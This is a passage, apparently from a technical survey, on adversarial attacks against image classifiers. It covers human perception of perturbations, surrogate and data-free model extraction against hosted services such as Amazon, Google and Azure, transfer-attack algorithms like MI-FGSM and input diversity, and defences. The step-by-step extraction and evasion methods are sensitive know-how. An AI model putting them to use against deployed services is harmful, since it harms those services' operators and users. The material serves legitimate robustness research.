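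On the 0-to-1 scale, the largest possible L2 distance between two images of this size is about 388, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Gaziv and colleagues chose a limit of 30 because random noise of that size does not stop people recognising objects. A perturbation of size 30 moves every value by about 20 brightness steps if it is spread evenly. If the attack changes only a quarter of the values, each can move by about 39 steps. By comparison, a perturbation that uses the full 16/255 on every value has an L2 size of only 24.

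The experiment therefore does not show that an attack at the usual budgets can make people see a picture of a dog as a bird. It also did not test whether people suspected manipulation, and someone who sees a convincing bird may have no reason to think the picture used to show a dog.

### Small shifts in judgement

A perturbation might influence people even when it does not change what they call the object. To look for such an effect, Elsayed and colleagues made the task hard by showing each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of high-contrast noise. Participants pressed a button to choose between two familiar classes, which came from one of three pairs: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage.

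The researchers created the perturbations by attacking ten networks together. They placed a layer in front of each network that imitates the eye by blurring the image away from the centre of gaze, so the attack could not rely on fine detail that a person would not see. The perturbation budget was 32/255, large enough for people to notice the changes on the screen.

Any noise might cause mistakes in a glimpse that short, so Elsayed and colleagues also ran a control in which they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. The flipped version has the same size and texture but no longer lines up with the picture. Flipped perturbations changed the answers of two networks outside the original ten on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the unflipped ones misled them on more than half.

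The 38 participants made more mistakes with the unflipped version. For cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people were less accurate on it than on the flipped one, as were 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes and 23 of 32 for the vegetables. Veerabadran and colleagues reported an average increase in errors of between 4 and 9 percentage points in an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants.

This control doesn't rule out the possibility that a perturbation lined up with a cat's face simply covers the details that distinguish it from a dog, while the flipped version covers something less important. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem in another test. They took an image that belonged to neither class, such as an aeroplane, perturbed it towards "dog" or "cat" at 40/255, and made participants choose between those two answers. If the perturbation merely degraded the image, the choices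 would split evenly. In all three groups, people chose the targeted class significantly more than half the time. The bias was clear in quick answers but not significant in the slowest third.

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the budgets to between 2/255 and 16/255. In their most informative experiment, 389 people saw two altered copies of the same photograph, for example an omelette perturbed towards "cat" in one copy and towards "truck" in the other. In some blocks of trials they chose the copy that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. Anyone who simply picked the more distorted copy would pick it under both questions, so a preference for distortion would cancel out.

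At 2/255, the smallest of the four budgets, people chose the copy that matched the question 52% of the time. Averaged over all four budgets, the figure was between 55% and 57%. A neural network not used to make the perturbations chose the matching copy 85.3% of the time at 2/255. The effect on people is real but tiny. At 2/255 it changes about two choices in a hundred, in a task that gives people no other basis for choosing, and the original content of an ordinary photograph easily outweighs it.

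Perturbations from some networks influenced people more than those from others. At 16/255, participants compared images from a convolutional network, which builds up its answer from small local filters, with images from a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of the picture directly. They chose the self-attention image as more like the intended class over 60% of the time. The self-attention perturbations also followed the edges of objects more closely. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks both respond to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. This idea is related to the non-robust features that some researchers use to explain transfer between networks.

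Earlier studies disagreed about how closely people's judgments of adversarial images match those of machines. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how a machine would label a range of adversarial images, including television static and collages of features, and found reliable agreement. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement was weak and variable, and that it fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and possible answers. People often seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. The omelette experiment is less open to that criticism because both copies come from the same original and differ only in the perturbation.

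### Equal norms and unequal visibility

All these budgets are limits on a norm, and norms predict visibility badly. Adding 8 brightness steps to every value in a photograph of a clear sky makes the sky slightly lighter, and a viewer without the original has nothing to compare it with. Adding 8 to a random half of the values and subtracting 8 from the rest gives the sky a grain that a careful viewer can see. Both changes have an L-infinity norm of 8/255 and, for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, an L2 norm of about 12.

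The norm of a change can also be very large when the image looks the same. Shifting a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel moves every value from one end of the range to the other. This is the largest distance possible, but the pattern looks the same.

How visible a perturbation is depends on the image it is added to, but a norm measures only the perturbation. In one experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues mirrored each perturbation from left to right, which leaves every norm unchanged. People still judged the images with the original perturbations to be more distorted than those with the mirrored ones.

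*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested the norms more directly. Participants watched an image change in different ways and marked when each change became just noticeable. If a norm matched human perception, all the just-noticeable changes would be the same size in that norm. Their sizes differed in L2, in L-infinity and in the sum of the absolute changes. The number of changed pixels doesn't predict visibility either, since a change to every pixel is invisible when faint but visible when strong.

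Published attacks also differ in visibility at the same budget. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks on models that describe images, all at 16/255. Ten participants each saw ten images from every attack and selected the 20 that looked most perturbed. They selected 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% of those from SSA-CWA and about 30% of those from each of two versions of M-Attack. The researchers told participants that exactly half of the images were perturbed, although all were. The four rates therefore had to average 50%, so they show which attacks were more visible but not how many images people would have flagged without that instruction.

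*Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) allows changes of up to 20/255 in the background and only 4/255 on the main object, because viewers pay less attention to the background. Its attack can also make the background less eye-catching without reducing the size of the perturbation. Training against a uniform budget of 8/255 does not prepare a classifier for either tactic.

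Researchers have tried to replace norms with measures computed from a neural network's internal features, which should respond to content more as people do. Fazlija and colleagues checked several of these measures against their human ratings. One common type compares the features of a whole set of altered images with those of real ones. It rated Natural Color Fool the most realistic of the six attacks and AdvPP the least, the reverse of the human ratings. TOPIQ, which scores images one by one, ranked the attacks more as people did but gave Natural Color Fool and AdvPP almost the same score. Fazlija and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, rate the images, and it marked 95% of those from Natural Color Fool as modified but only 29% of those from AdvPP.

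### What the common budgets look like

Most attacks on photographs use an L-infinity budget of 4/255, 8/255 or 16/255. The table gives the largest L2 size each allows at 224 by 224 pixels, along with the detection rates from two studies in which people were told to look for perturbations.

| Budget | Largest L2 size | Perturbed images that people detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 6.1 | A majority (Redgrave and Czajka) |
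| 8/255 | 12.2 | Over 80% (Redgrave and Czajka); 27.4% (M-Attack-V2) |
| 16/255 | 24.3 | 42% (M-Attack-V2) |

The M-Attack-V2 figures come from a separate test in *Pushing the Frontier*, in which people saw 25 clean and 25 perturbed images in random order. They missed more than half of the perturbed images even at a budget of 16/255. At 8/255, they also made more mistakes on the clean images, which is consistent with more guessing.

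The two results at 8/255 differ widely. Participants in the bird study were given sample perturbations and saw each photograph five times. The two studies also used different pictures and attacks, and the comparison at 16/255 shows how much the attack alone can affect the result. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the difference.

At a perturbation of 4/255, a person who glances at a photograph without expecting a change will probably not notice one. At 8/255, someone who looks for it can often find a faint texture, especially in smooth areas such as sky or skin. At 16/255, the texture may be obvious or hard to find, depending on the attack, but the object in a photograph of ordinary size almost always remains recognisable. When a paper calls a perturbation of 16/255 imperceptible without testing it on viewers, it is safest to take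 this to mean that people would still give the picture its original label.

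## A surrogate trained on the target's answers

An attacker who can only query a classifier can train a surrogate on its answers and use the surrogate to craft the perturbations. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that this works on classifiers that outside companies had trained and hosted. They didn't know the classifiers' parameters or architecture, and used only the labels the classifiers returned.

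### How the attacker builds the surrogate

The attacker needs images to send to the target. Papernot and colleagues tried random noise, but surrogates trained on it did not learn to imitate the target, probably because noise looks nothing like the pictures the target normally receives. Real images work better, but tens of thousands of them are expensive to collect. Their method therefore starts with a few images and makes more from them:

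1. Collect a small starting set, such as ten pictures of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture suited to the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Send the images to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the surrogate from scratch on all the labelled images.
5. Make one new image from each existing one and go back to step 3.

The fifth step is known as Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of each of the surrogate's outputs with respect to each pixel. For an image $x$ that the target has labelled $O(x)$, the attacker takes the row of the matrix for that label and moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\lambda$, up or down according to the sign of its entry:

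$$S_{\rho+1} = \big\{\, x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(J_F(x)[O(x)]\big) : x \in S_\rho \,\big\} \cup S_\rho .$$

Here $F$ is the surrogate and $S_\rho$ is the set of images after $\rho$ rounds. With $\lambda = 0.1$ on the 0-to-1 scale, a pixel at 0.40 moves to 0.50 if its derivative is positive and to 0.30 if it is negative. The aim is to query the target in the directions in which the surrogate's output changes fastest, so that the surrogate's class boundaries come to resemble the target's.

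As written, the formula raises the surrogate's probability for the label and so moves the image deeper into its class. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) instead describes the method with the gradient of the loss, which has the opposite sign and moves the image towards the boundary. The original team's refinement, in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), uses both directions by reversing the sign of the step every three rounds. After nine rounds, the surrogate agreed with a neural network target on 89.28% of test digits, compared with 78.01% when the sign stayed the same.

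Each round doubles the number of images, so $n$ starting images require $n \cdot 2^\rho$ queries. A hundred images take 6,400 queries after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. To slow this growth, the team used reservoir sampling, a way to draw a fixed number of items at random from a list of any length. The first $\sigma$ rounds double the set as before. Each later round augments only $\kappa$ randomly chosen images, which brings the total to

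$$n \cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa\,(\rho - \sigma).$$

With $\sigma = 3$ and $\kappa = 400$, six rounds take 800 + 1,200 = 2,000 queries, and ten rounds take 3,600. With both sampling and the alternating step, the surrogate agreed with the neural network target on 82.90% of digits, still more than the original method achieved with many times as many queries.

### Digits on MetaMind and traffic signs

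MetaMind was an online service that trained neural networks on data its customers uploaded. Papernot and colleagues gave it 50,000 MNIST digits. After 36 hours they had access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, but no information about its design.

The researchers trained two surrogates. The first started from 150 images in the MNIST test set, and the second from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad to check whether the attack required images from the same source as the target's training data. After six rounds, the first surrogate classified 81.20% of test digits correctly and the second 67.00%. The paper reports 6,400 queries, which matches the second surrogate's 100 starting images doubled six times. The same doubling would have required 9,600 queries for the first.

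The researchers then ran FGSM on each surrogate with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and sent the 10,000 altered test digits to MetaMind. It mislabelled 84.24% of those made on the first surrogate and 78.72% of those made on the second, so starting from hand-drawn digits lowered the rate by only about 5.5 percentage points. Both rates include digits that MetaMind would have got wrong anyway, but because its error rate was about 5%, these add only about one percentage point.

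The attack did not let the researchers choose which wrong label MetaMind gave. As they increased $\varepsilon$, MetaMind labelled more and more of the digits as 4 or 8, regardless of the true digit.

They also trained their own target to distinguish 43 kinds of German traffic sign in colour pictures, and built surrogates from 500 or 1,000 starting images. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the target mislabelled between 64.24% and 69.03% of the altered signs. Doubling the starting sets six times requires 32,000 and 64,000 queries, so even small photographs needed several times as many queries as digits.

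### Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with classifiers that Amazon's and Google's machine learning services had trained automatically. Each had an accuracy of about 92%. One surrogate was a neural network and the other was a linear model (logistic regression). The table gives the share of altered digits that each service mislabelled at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The last row gives the results with the alternating step and reservoir sampling.

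| Queries | Amazon, neural surrogate | Amazon, linear surrogate | Google, neural surrogate | Google, linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

The best-known figures from these experiments, 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google, took only 800 queries each. Amazon's documentation, however, showed that its service had trained a logistic regression model. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that a linear classifier mislabels almost every digit at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ when the attacker has its gradients. The Amazon result therefore shows that an attacker can copy a weak model with few queries, but it is weak evidence about deep networks. Google did not disclose what kind of model it used.

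### A visible change on an easy task

An $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 is 30% of the brightness range, or about 76 of the 255 steps. Wherever the attack brightens the black background of a digit, the background turns visibly grey. The paper calls the perturbation harmless to human recognition in the sense that people can still read the digit, but anyone would notice the change.

The traffic-sign perturbations were probably much smaller, although the paper gives the same $\varepsilon$, because the researchers had divided the pixel values by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation was about a quarter of the brightness range, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 corresponds to roughly 19 steps.

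The attack on digits weakens quickly at smaller budgets. Papernot and colleagues ran calibration tests on a target they had trained themselves, using a surrogate with the same architecture, which should favour the attacker. The surrogate's adversarial examples transferred for 85.22% of digits at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and for 22.35% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. MetaMind's classifier seems to have been easier to mislead, since it labelled 89% of altered threes as eights at $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

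Papernot and colleagues also conclude that a surrogate's accuracy has no strong correlation with transfer, because on traffic signs a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy did as well as or better than two with 71.42%. In their calibration tests on digits, however, accuracy and transfer had a correlation of about 0.88. These tests covered nine surrogate architectures, with accuracies from 69% to 83%, and measured transfer at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. The three networks without convolutional layers had the lowest accuracy and the lowest transfer, between 43% and 54%. The copy of the target's architecture was highest on both, with 75.74% transfer. Accuracy was thus a fair guide among surrogates trained in the same way on digits, though later experiments on photographs produced some striking exceptions.

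### Surrogates trained without real images

Papernot and colleagues' attacker needs at least a few suitable pictures, a requirement later researchers tried to remove. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls their approach data-free model extraction. The attacker knows nothing about the target's training data and uses the target's answers to improve artificial queries.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *DaST*, trained a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, alongside the surrogate. The target labels the generated images, and the surrogate learns to give the same answers. The generator learns to produce images on which the two still disagree. Left to itself, a generator of this kind may produce images from only a few classes, so Zhou and colleagues gave it a separate branch for each class and added a penalty to its loss:

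$$L_G = e^{-d(T(\hat{x}),\,F(\hat{x}))} + 0.2 \cdot \mathrm{CE}\big(F(\hat{x}),\, n\big).$$

In this formula $\hat{x}$ is the generated image, $T$ the target, $F$ the surrogate and $d$ the distance between their answers. The first term shrinks as this distance grows. The second is the cross-entropy between the surrogate's answer and the class $n$ that the generator was supposed to produce. It uses the surrogate's answer because the attacker cannot compute gradients through the target.

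Zhou and colleagues attacked the example digit classifier from a Microsoft Azure tutorial. They trained a surrogate using only the labels the classifier returned, and I-FGSM perturbations made with this surrogate misled the classifier on 98.35% of digits. The attack took 20 million queries, and the perturbations changed a typical pixel by about 43 brightness steps.

The experiment also tested a surrogate trained on the ordinary MNIST images without querying Azure, a comparison the 2016 papers lack. With FGSM, this surrogate misled the classifier on 77.96% of digits, compared with 98.21% for the surrogate trained on the target's answers. A large part of the success on digits may therefore come from the ease of the task and the size of the perturbation.

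On CIFAR-10 the labels-only version did much worse. It misled the target on at most 28.42% of images, while an ordinary network trained on the CIFAR-10 training set reached 59.18% without any queries. When the target also returned probabilities, the data-free surrogate did about as well as the ordinary network, at 59.71%, although it classified only 25.15% of test images correctly. Changing the surrogate from ResNet-50 to VGG-13, which has a similar architecture to the VGG-16 target, raised the share of images that misled the target to 93.13%. An attacker in this setting would not normally know which architecture to choose.

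MAZE also trains a generator to find disagreements, but it estimates how the target's answers would change with the image. The attacker sends the target slightly altered copies of an image and compares the probabilities it returns. Kariyappa and colleagues estimate the effect of the pixel values (3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image) this way, then use ordinary backpropagation to calculate the effect of the generator's parameters. Estimating the effect of each of the millions of parameters directly would take far too many queries.

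The resulting copies reached 91% to 99% of the target's accuracy on four image sets, including CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs. In the same comparison, copies made with Jacobian-based augmentation reached 13% to 69%, with the lowest figure on traffic signs. Given 100 real training images, an extended version of MAZE reached 97% to 100% and used 2 to 24 times fewer queries. These figures measure how well the copies classify, not how well their perturbations transfer.

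### Harder images and fewer queries

*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of training a surrogate on CIFAR-10. Each method could use up to 150,000 queries to the target, which returned only labels. The table shows the success of I-FGSM with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The third method comes from *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), and TEBA is a later data-free method designed to use fewer queries.

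| Method | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | 10.76% | 3.19% |
| DaST | 11.94% | 3.71% |
| Data-Free Model Extraction | 19.54% | 10.95% |
| TEBA | 55.43% | 29.76% |
| Shi and colleagues | 70.79% | 70.72% |

The limit puts DaST at a disadvantage, since it used 20 million queries in its own tests. But more queries do not seem to make Jacobian-based augmentation work on photographs. Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, tested the method with 102,400 label queries. On MNIST, the surrogate agreed with an ordinary target network on about 96% of test images. On CIFAR-10, neither this method nor three related ones produced a useful copy, even though the target was a small network with only 80.21% accuracy.

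Shi and colleagues generated their images with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, using prompts such as "a photo of a" followed by a class name. They first trained the surrogate on 200,000 of these images, then adjusted it to the target's labels. The surrogate reached 80.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 before the first query, and 200,000 queries raised that to 87.86%, compared with about 93% for the target. Most of the surrogate's accuracy therefore came from the image generator rather than the target.

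During training on the generated pictures, transfer peaked within the first five passes through the data and then declined while accuracy kept rising, so the most accurate surrogate was also not the best one for an attack. Two of the paper's success rates call for caution. The 98.68% in its abstract is far above anything in the labels-only comparison, and its targeted attack works as well as its untargeted one, although targeted perturbations usually transfer much less often.

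The copies get worse with more classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Shi and colleagues' surrogate reached 45.97% accuracy after 200,000 label queries, compared with 64.55% for the target.

An attacker can also train a surrogate on the answers of other models, without querying the target. *Teach Me to Trick* (Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri, 2025) used distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of larger "teachers". The student learned from two CIFAR-10 networks, and its PGD perturbations misled a third network, GoogLeNet, on 95% of images. Attacking the two teachers together raised this to 96%, but took 200 seconds for 10,000 images instead of 33. The distortion was large, changing a typical pixel by about 25 brightness steps.

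### What the queries cost

Once the surrogate is trained, the attacker can perturb any number of images without further queries. A direct attack needs no surrogate but must query the target repeatedly for every image. Zhou and colleagues ran the Boundary attack, a direct attack that also uses only labels, on the Azure classifier. It succeeded on every digit, with perturbations of about the same size, and averaged 671 queries per image. At that rate, their 20 million training queries would have been enough for direct attacks on about 30,000 digits, and the 800 queries that Papernot and colleagues used on Amazon's model would have been enough for one.

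The difference matters when a service limits how fast customers can send images. At one query per second, 6,400 queries take less than two hours, but 20 million take about 230 days.

An attack can also combine surrogates with direct queries. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, look for the direction in which the smallest change to the original image produces a wrong label. Measuring how large a change is needed in any one direction takes many queries, so they use the gradients of surrogates to help choose which directions to try. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, their method needed fewer queries than eleven earlier methods.

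### Limiting, watching and blurring the answers

The simplest defence is to return labels without probabilities. This would stop MAZE as published, and it halved DaST's success on CIFAR-10. But it does not protect a digit classifier, and Shi and colleagues' result of 70.79% shows that it is not enough for small photographs either.

A service can also look for suspicious queries. Jacobian-based augmentation produces an obvious pattern: each new image differs from an earlier one by exactly $\lambda$ in almost every pixel, except those at the edge of the brightness range. To detect this, the service has to link the two images, and Papernot and colleagues point out that several users could divide the queries among themselves. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes copying through many accounts as the modern form of the threat. DaST's generated images are even harder to link because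 they are never variations of one original. None of these papers measures how many queries an attacker could make before a service that monitors them noticed, so the value of monitoring remains uncertain. Monitoring offers no protection when the classifier runs on a device the attacker owns, as Moshruba and Parsa note.

Moshruba and Parsa attacked a spiking neural network, which works with pulses instead of continuous values. The network converts each pixel into random pulses, with more pulses for brighter pixels, so it can give the same image different labels. Targeted perturbations transferred to it 54% less often on average than to an ordinary network. On MNIST, sending each image five times and keeping the most frequent label restored targeted transfer to the level of the ordinary network, within the original limit of 102,400 queries.

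Another approach is to make the target harder to mislead, without interfering with the queries. Papernot and colleagues added adversarial digits to the training data of the Google model, but digits crafted on a new surrogate still misled the retrained model 94.2% of the time after three rounds and every time after six. Proper adversarial training requires generating new adversarial examples throughout training. Google's service did not allow this, so they did it with a network of their own.

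The size of the training perturbations determined the outcome. The table shows the success of FGSM against the adversarially trained network, with the attack's perturbations computed either on the network itself or on a surrogate.

| $\varepsilon$ in training | $\varepsilon$ in the attack | Made on the target | Made on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
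| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

After the target was trained against perturbations of size 0.15, attacks using the surrogate worked better than attacks using the target's own gradients. An attacker with full access should never do worse than one without it, so those gradients must have been misleading, and a test that relied on them would have overstated the target's robustness. Training at 0.3 stopped nearly all perturbations of that size from both kinds of attack.

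## Publicly available models used as surrogates

Anyone can download a network trained on ImageNet and compute its gradients. An attacker who uses such a network to make perturbations sends the target nothing until the altered image is ready, so limiting or monitoring queries does not help the defender. But without querying the target, the attacker cannot fit the surrogate to it, so the attack depends on the two networks making the same mistakes.

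### Why a chosen label rarely transferred

Early tests of transfer used small pictures and small networks. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) used ImageNet instead. They took five public networks (three ResNets of different depths, GoogLeNet and VGG-16) and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. For each photograph, they picked a wrong label far in meaning from the true one. They perturbed the images using one network and 100 steps of Adam, a standard optimiser, then tested them on the other four.

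Untargeted perturbations made on one network misled the others on 61% to 95% of images. Targeted perturbations always produced the chosen label on the network they were made on, but did so at most 4% of the time on the others. The typical change to a brightness value was about 23 steps, more than the 16 steps that a budget of 16/255 allows.

To see why, Liu and colleagues took a photograph of an anemone fish and mapped the label each network gave as they altered the image along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random one. The region labelled correctly had nearly the same outline on every network. Further out the maps differed, even among the three ResNets. An untargeted attack only has to leave the shared central region, whereas a targeted attack has to reach the region for one particular label, which lies in different places on different networks.

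Each map contained only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. A single-step attack searches along one line, so it will usually miss the chosen label even on the surrogate. The maps cover a single photograph, but they are consistent with a measurement on the whole test set, in which the gradients of any two networks were almost at right angles for most images.

Liu and colleagues then attacked several networks together. With $J_i(x')_t$ for the probability that network $i$ gives the chosen class $t$, they solved

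$$\min_{x'}\; -\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, J_i(x')_t\Big) + \lambda\, d(x, x'),$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1 and $d$ measures the size of the change. They gave the networks equal weights and set $\lambda$ to zero, so only the number and length of the steps limited the perturbation. The table shows how often a network gave the chosen label when the attacker had no access to it.

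| Network attacked | Best single surrogate | The four other networks together |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% |

The ResNets were the easiest to fool, probably because the surrogates for each included the other two. The joint perturbations were also larger, at about 30 brightness steps, but size alone does not explain why they worked better, since larger perturbations from a single network did no better than smaller ones. When the attack did not aim for a particular label, four surrogates misled the fifth network on at least 94% of images, with a typical change of 17 steps.

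The last test was on Clarifai.com, a commercial labelling service that had trained its model on undisclosed data. Of the targeted images made on four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the true content, and 18% received labels close to the target label. For images made on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. For example, Clarifai labelled a picture of rose hips with the target "stupa" as "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". The researchers judged these matches themselves, because Clarifai used its own vocabulary. The perturbations that worked best were about twice as large as a budget of 16/255 allows.

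### Overfitting and momentum

The maps also show how an attack can fool only its surrogate. The region that VGG-16 labelled correctly contained a small hole where it gave a wrong label, and the other networks had no such hole. An attack that uses VGG-16 as its surrogate and follows its gradient may end up there.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, varied the number of I-FGSM steps on Inception v3 from one to ten and found that success on other networks gradually fell as the steps increased. They compare making a perturbation to training a model, with the surrogates as the training data. A perturbation tuned too closely to one surrogate fails on other networks, much as a model that has memorised its training images fails on new ones. Many remedies therefore come from methods that help models generalise.

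Their own remedy was momentum. MI-FGSM keeps a running total of past gradients and takes the sign of the total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{ x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}) \big\}.$$

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its entries' absolute values stops an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the previous total each step keeps, and attacks transferred best near $\mu = 1$, the value that keeps all of it.

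Suppose the scaled gradient entries for one brightness value are 5, −3 and 4 over three steps. I-FGSM moves the value up, down and up, leaving it one step above where it began. MI-FGSM with $\mu = 1$ has running totals of 5, 2 and 6, so it moves the value up three times.

At a budget of 16/255, perturbations made on Inception v3 with I-FGSM misled Inception v4 on 22.8% of images, compared with 28.2% for single-step FGSM and 48.8% for MI-FGSM. Both iterated attacks misled Inception v3 itself on every image. Dong and colleagues suggest that MI-FGSM's steadier direction moves the image past regions that only the surrogate misclassifies. They also offer a simpler explanation: pixel values that keep moving in the same direction end up further from the original, which gives the perturbation a larger L2 norm under the same L-infinity limit. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

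### Averaging gradients over nearby points

A gradient at a single point can reflect a local peculiarity of the surrogate. Variance tuning (VMI-FGSM, 2021) corrects for this by sampling images close to the current one. Wang and colleagues define the correction as

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\nabla_{x'} L(x', y)\big] - \nabla_x L(x, y),$$

where $x'$ ranges over the neighbourhood of $x$. The attack adds $V(x)$ to the current gradient before updating the momentum. In this form the current gradient cancels out, and the attack simply follows the average gradient of the neighbourhood. Each neighbour it samples costs another backward pass.

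Later methods look for flat maxima, where the loss is high at the perturbed image and all around it. Another network's loss will peak in slightly different places, so an image on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss may have a low loss on the target, while one on a broad plateau probably will not. Maximin Expected Flatness (MEF) searches for the points near the current image where the loss is lowest and raises the loss there too.

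### Resizing, shifting and scaling

An attacker can also transform the image before each gradient computation. The perturbation $\delta$ then has to work on average over many versions of the picture:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_T\big[ L\big(f(T(x+\delta)),\, y\big) \big].$$

Here $f$ is the surrogate and $T$ a random transformation. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, took the idea from data augmentation, the practice of training a network on altered copies of its images. Their procedure repeats these steps:

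1. With probability one half, enlarge the 299-by-299 image to a random size below 330 and pad it with zeros to 330 by 330, placing it at random inside the border. Otherwise leave it alone.
2. Compute the loss on the result and trace the gradient back to the original pixels.
3. Take the usual I-FGSM or MI-FGSM step and clip.

Xie and colleagues tested random resizing and momentum on 5,000 images with a maximum perturbation of 15/255. Perturbations made on Inception v3 misled Inception v4 on 14.8% of images with I-FGSM alone, 35.5% with random resizing added, 36.6% with momentum added and 63.9% with both. All four versions misled Inception v3 itself on 99.9% of images. Transforming the image at every step raises transfer further but lowers success on the surrogate, because the attack never uses the untransformed image.

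Gu and colleagues describe two related methods. The translation-invariant method looks for a perturbation that still works when the image shifts by a few pixels. It smooths the gradient with a small filter, which has nearly the same effect as running the network on every shifted copy. The scale-invariant method averages gradients over copies of the image with all brightness values divided by 1, 2, 4 and so on. A network's loss tends to be about the same on these darker copies as on the original, so each copy acts somewhat like an additional surrogate.

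*The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that transformations can reduce transfer when the surrogate is adversarially trained, and that resizing causes most of the reduction.

### Combining several surrogates

Liu and colleagues averaged the networks' probabilities, which has a drawback for targeted attacks. Suppose three networks give the chosen class 99% and a fourth gives it 1%. The average is 74.5%, for a loss of only 0.29, so fooling the fourth network would reduce the loss very little. Averaging the four separate losses gives 1.16. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, some of the networks used to make the perturbation resisted it, and they suggest the reason is that the objective does not directly require the attack to fool any individual network.

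Dong and colleagues compared untargeted attacks that combined several networks by averaging their logits, probabilities or losses. With MI-FGSM and three surrogates, averaging logits misled Inception v3 on 87.9% of images, compared with 83.3% for probabilities and 81.9% for losses. The best single surrogate reached 69.8%. Averaging logits also worked best against the three other targets they tried.

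They then attacked networks that had been trained on perturbations generated with other models. Attacks using one ordinary surrogate misled these defended networks on 7.8% to 26.1% of images, and attacks using six surrogates together misled them on 23.3% to 40.3%. Two of the six had the same kind of defence as the target, an advantage an attacker may not have. The method won both attack tracks of a 2017 contest at the NIPS machine learning conference. Xie and colleagues later added random resizing. Their attack had an average success rate of 73.0% against the contest's top defences and official baselines, 6.6 percentage points higher than the winning entry.

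### One benchmark for more than a hundred attacks

Researchers who propose an attack choose their own baselines, so results from different papers are hard to compare. In 2026, Wang and colleagues reran the attacks under one set of conditions. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a ResNet-50 surrogate unless a method required another, and a perturbation budget of 16/255, which may leave visible texture. Untargeted attacks ran for ten steps.

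The test models were four convolutional networks (including the surrogate), four vision transformers or related designs, and five defences. One defence is an adversarially trained network. Another, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. The other three try to clean the image before it is classified. HGD and NRP use networks trained to do this, while DiffPure adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model.

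The published averages include the surrogate, which almost every attack fools nearly every time, so the last column of the table excludes the surrogate. DIM, by Xie and colleagues, uses random resizing with momentum. L2T learns which transformations to combine at each step, and OPS combines many transformations with random changes to the image.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Published average, 13 models | Average without ResNet-50 |
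|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 30.3% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| DIM | 98.7% | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| L2T | 99.5% | 76.4% | 74.5% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 77.5% | 75.7% |
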